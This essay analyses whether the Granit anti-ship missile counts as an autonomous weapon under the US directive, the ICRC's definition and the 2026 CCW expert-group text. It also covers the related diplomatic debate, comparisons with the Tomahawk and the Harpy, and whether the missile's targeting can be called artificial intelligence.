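US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may also rank the selected targets by itself.

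A Granit fired at a reported carrier group fits the semi-autonomous category fairly well. The commander selected the group, and dividing up the ships within it looks like the kind of ranking the directive allows. So this division of targets, the Granit's most famous feature, would not make it autonomous in the American sense. A missile that simply homed on the largest echo would be semi-autonomous for the same reason. But the directive also requires the selected targets to be "specific". If the crew fired on an hour-old report and the missiles attacked whatever carrier-like formation they found, it would be hard to argue that anyone had selected those ships.

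The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used a broader definition in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. Under that definition, a person activates the weapon, and it later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description, or "target profile". The user doesn't choose the particular target and may not know what it is, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

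Both versions of the Granit meet the ICRC's definition. The target profile is the set of stored ship types and formations in the fullest accounts, and just "the largest echo near this point" in the simplest. The definition probably excludes only a Granit fired at a lone ship that the crew had already identified, with nothing else nearby that the seeker could mistake for it.

The third definition comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and nearly 130 countries agreed on it in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes its main sentence in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal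 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components that, without intervention by its operator, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result.

Warships have crews, so the condition about loss of life hardly matters here. The exception for weapons sent against a specific target or a "specific group of targets" matters more for the Granit. Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the group understood this phrase to mean a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, "for example, a particular formation". His words come from a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. If they set only a category of target and the system chooses objects within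 it, the exception does not apply.

That example could almost describe a Granit attack. The exception would cover a crew that fired at a formation they had identified, regardless of how the missiles then divided the ships among themselves, but not a crew that entered "aircraft carrier" and an area of sea.

| Definition | Granit as the fullest accounts describe it | Granit that homes on the largest ship |
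|---|---|---|
| US directive | Semi-autonomous if the crew selected a specific formation | The same |
| ICRC, 2021 | Autonomous | Autonomous, except perhaps against a lone, identified ship |
| UN text, 2026 | Outside the definition if the crew identified the formation; inside if they set only a type of ship and an area | The same |

### Two words in the wrong order

The result under the UN text depends on word order. In the debate on 31 August, Bangladesh asked for "a group of specific targets" instead of "a specific group of targets" (United Nations, 2026). Its delegate argued that people should determine each target within the group, because human control "should not end with defining a category of targets". Panama and Colombia also preferred this wording. South Korea thought that moving "specific" would make it redundant.

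The two versions give opposite answers for the Granit. Suppose a satellite or patrol aircraft reported a carrier and several escorts, and the commander decided to attack them. The ships would be a specific group, but they wouldn't be a group of specific targets in Bangladesh's sense unless someone had approved an attack on each ship individually. The chair's explanation keeps the first reading, so it allows for a missile that chooses its own ship.

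The exception is also hard to reconcile with the chair's insistence that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, because the exception depends on what the crew did before a particular attack. A crew can fire the Granit at a well-identified formation or, less responsibly, at a stretch of ocean where somebody suspects there is a carrier. If capability decides the matter, the missile is always an autonomous weapon, but if the crew's preparation decides it, the same missile can be autonomous in one attack and not in the next. The chair asked states to read the sentences together, which doesn't really settle which test applies.

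Sari also sees a difficulty in deciding where the weapon system ends. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final text requires only that they operate together. Sari worries that this could include sensors and computers that only might contribute to an attack. Under the new wording, all 24 missiles in a Granit salvo could count as one weapon system, perhaps along with the Legenda satellites that supplied the target designation. A lawyer would then have to ask whether anybody in the chain from satellite to warhead had identified the ships as targets, and could not judge the missile by itself.

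### What the November conference decided

The expert group called its definition a working one, and it is not binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left the instrument's legal status open.

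Løvold favours a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia. Ziegler (2026) also reports, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia, which still has Granits at sea, can block any definition that would restrict them.

There is no sign that Russian diplomats had the Granit in mind. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate argued to the conference's preparatory committee in September that existing law already covers such weapons and that each state should decide how people control them. The delegate did not mention the missile. In a 2017 working paper, Russia had complained that the main problem in the debate was the lack of working examples of lethal autonomous weapons. That complaint seems inconsistent with the claim on Russian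 news sites that the Granit has chosen its own targets since 1983.

### Who would call it what

The Granit seems to be rarely discussed in the policy debate. Neither the chair's explanation of the exception nor the ICRC's submission to the August session mentions it. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, examines the American Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the Israeli Harpy in his book *Army of None* (2018), and these are much more common examples. The positions below therefore concern homing missiles or existing weapons in general, and applying them to the Granit is an inference.

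Autonomous weapons are not new. The ICRC argued in 2016 that some weapons already in service select and attack targets by themselves, and that people could learn from them which kinds of autonomy are acceptable. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors who oppose a ban, argued in 2013 that weapons become automated in small steps, so it is very hard to decide where a ban should begin. On this view, a broad enough ban would make the Granit illegal along with many Western missiles.

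**People chose the targets.** This is the position of the US directive, and Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended it for homing munitions in 2015. They noted that such weapons date back to the Second World War and counted them as semi-autonomous, because a person decides what to attack and the seeker only carries out that decision. Turkey took a related position in September 2026, when its delegate said that references to control and human judgement in the UN text should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

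The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It means that people should know enough about each attack and have enough influence over it to be responsible for it. In 2021 Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation in air defence systems had already weakened that control and made the weaker control seem normal. Their argument is about air defence, but the change from the P-6 to the Granit would fit it well, because the P-6's operator looked at a radar picture and picked a ship, and nobody did this for the Granit.

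### The Tomahawk and the Harpy

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service at about the same time as the Granit but was slower. At about 880 km/h, it took half an hour to reach its full range of about 450 km. A ship at 30 knots can move 28 km in that time, so the missile flew a search pattern to find it. Because it searched a larger area for longer than the Granit did, the case for calling it an autonomous weapon is rather stronger, though a commander still sent it after ships that somebody had reported. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s without ever using it in combat.

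Israel's Harpy is a clearer case. Its crew launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars, and it circles for a couple of hours until it detects a radar signal of the right kind, then dives into the source. The crew don't need to know of any particular radar, or even that one is there, which makes the Harpy autonomous under all three definitions. A Granit cannot wait for a target to appear. It passes through the area once, at supersonic speed, and is useless without a report of where the ships are.

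### How much the crew controlled

How much control a Granit crew had depends partly on the age of the target report. Ireland's delegate made a similar point about autonomous systems in the August debate, saying that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exception for specific targets to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and New Zealand supported the idea.

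The Granit's flight was short enough to limit this problem. On the earlier figures, the target could be anywhere in a circle of about 340 square kilometres if the report was fresh, or about 4,600 if it was half an hour old. The commander knew these limits before firing, and the missile could not keep searching for hours as a Harpy can. "Semi-autonomous" seems a fair description of a Granit fired on a fresh report.

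Civilian ships make the delay more serious. Suppose merchant ships are scattered at random over the sea, with an average of one per 1,000 square kilometres. The chance of finding at least one in the smaller circle is

1 − e^(−0.34) ≈ 29%

and in the larger circle it is

1 − e^(−4.6) ≈ 99%.

The shipping density is invented, and real ships keep to lanes, but the difference shows why a crew that identified its target well at launch might still endanger a tanker. The Pacific Fleet closed the area to civilian traffic before the Omsk fired, which a submarine in a war could not do.

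The elaborate version of the Granit, which compares ships with stored types and formations, may reject a lone tanker, while the simpler version, which homes on the largest echo, will attack one that is close enough to the expected position. The elaborate version leaves more of the decision to a computer but would probably be safer for civilians, so a label such as "autonomous" is a poor guide to how dangerous the missile was to bystanders.

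The crew could not call the missile back, but that alone does not make a weapon autonomous, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. However, a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a Granit turns towards a ship that it has found for itself. If a neutral liner entered the area after launch, the crew would not have known, and could have done nothing even if they had. This is the best evidence for the claim that human control was weakening, though the navy may have thought this loss of control worth accepting so that the submarine could stay under water.

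The warning that a ban would cover such missiles looks weaker against the rules now proposed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", a category in which it includes warships. A conventional Granit fired at a carrier group could satisfy that restriction, but it would still have to meet the requirements for predictable effects and human control. In its 2021 position, the ICRC also called for people to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon, which the Granit's crew could not do.

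FAS gives the yield of the missile's nuclear warhead as 500 kilotons, enough to wreck ships several kilometres from the explosion. Because the blast could destroy most of a tight formation, the missile's choice of ship matters much less than it would with a conventional warhead, and finding the right formation matters far more. Somebody in authority would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, but the missile's computer would have determined exactly where it exploded, after it was too late for anyone to call off the attack. That is very hard to reconcile with the ICRC's demand that users be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The UN text may not cover this case, since the CCW deals with conventional weapons.

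### Whether to call it artificial intelligence

Russian accounts sometimes go beyond autonomy and credit the Granit with artificial intelligence. The best support for this is the 2022 article in which Sharov and colleagues at Granit-Electron wrote that the company's control systems meet a Russian standard's definition of AI.

They may well be right about the definition. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy describes AI as a set of technologies that imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results comparable to a person's. With the P-6, a person had to pick the aircraft carrier out of a group of radar echoes, so a computer that does this can plausibly qualify as AI under such a definition. Researchers in the 1970s also used the term AI for programs that followed rules written by hand.

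But the strategy's description also mentions self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and nothing in the accounts of the Granit suggests that it did either. Its engineers wrote the rules and stored the ship types in advance. The missile could combine these with what its radar detected, and the outcome could surprise the crew, but it could not work out a new rule or improve from one firing to the next. The 2022 article is weak evidence about software from the 1970s, because it describes the company's systems in general and appeared when a Russian defence firm had every reason to present its work as AI.

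None of the three definitions of an autonomous weapon requires AI. A fixed rule such as "attack the largest echo within 15 km" can select a target without human help, just as a more complex program can. Fixed rules help with control in one way, because an engineer with the program and a list of echoes could work out in advance which ship the missile would choose. But the submarine's commander did not have the program to study, and the missile would detect the echoes only after it was beyond the commander's control.
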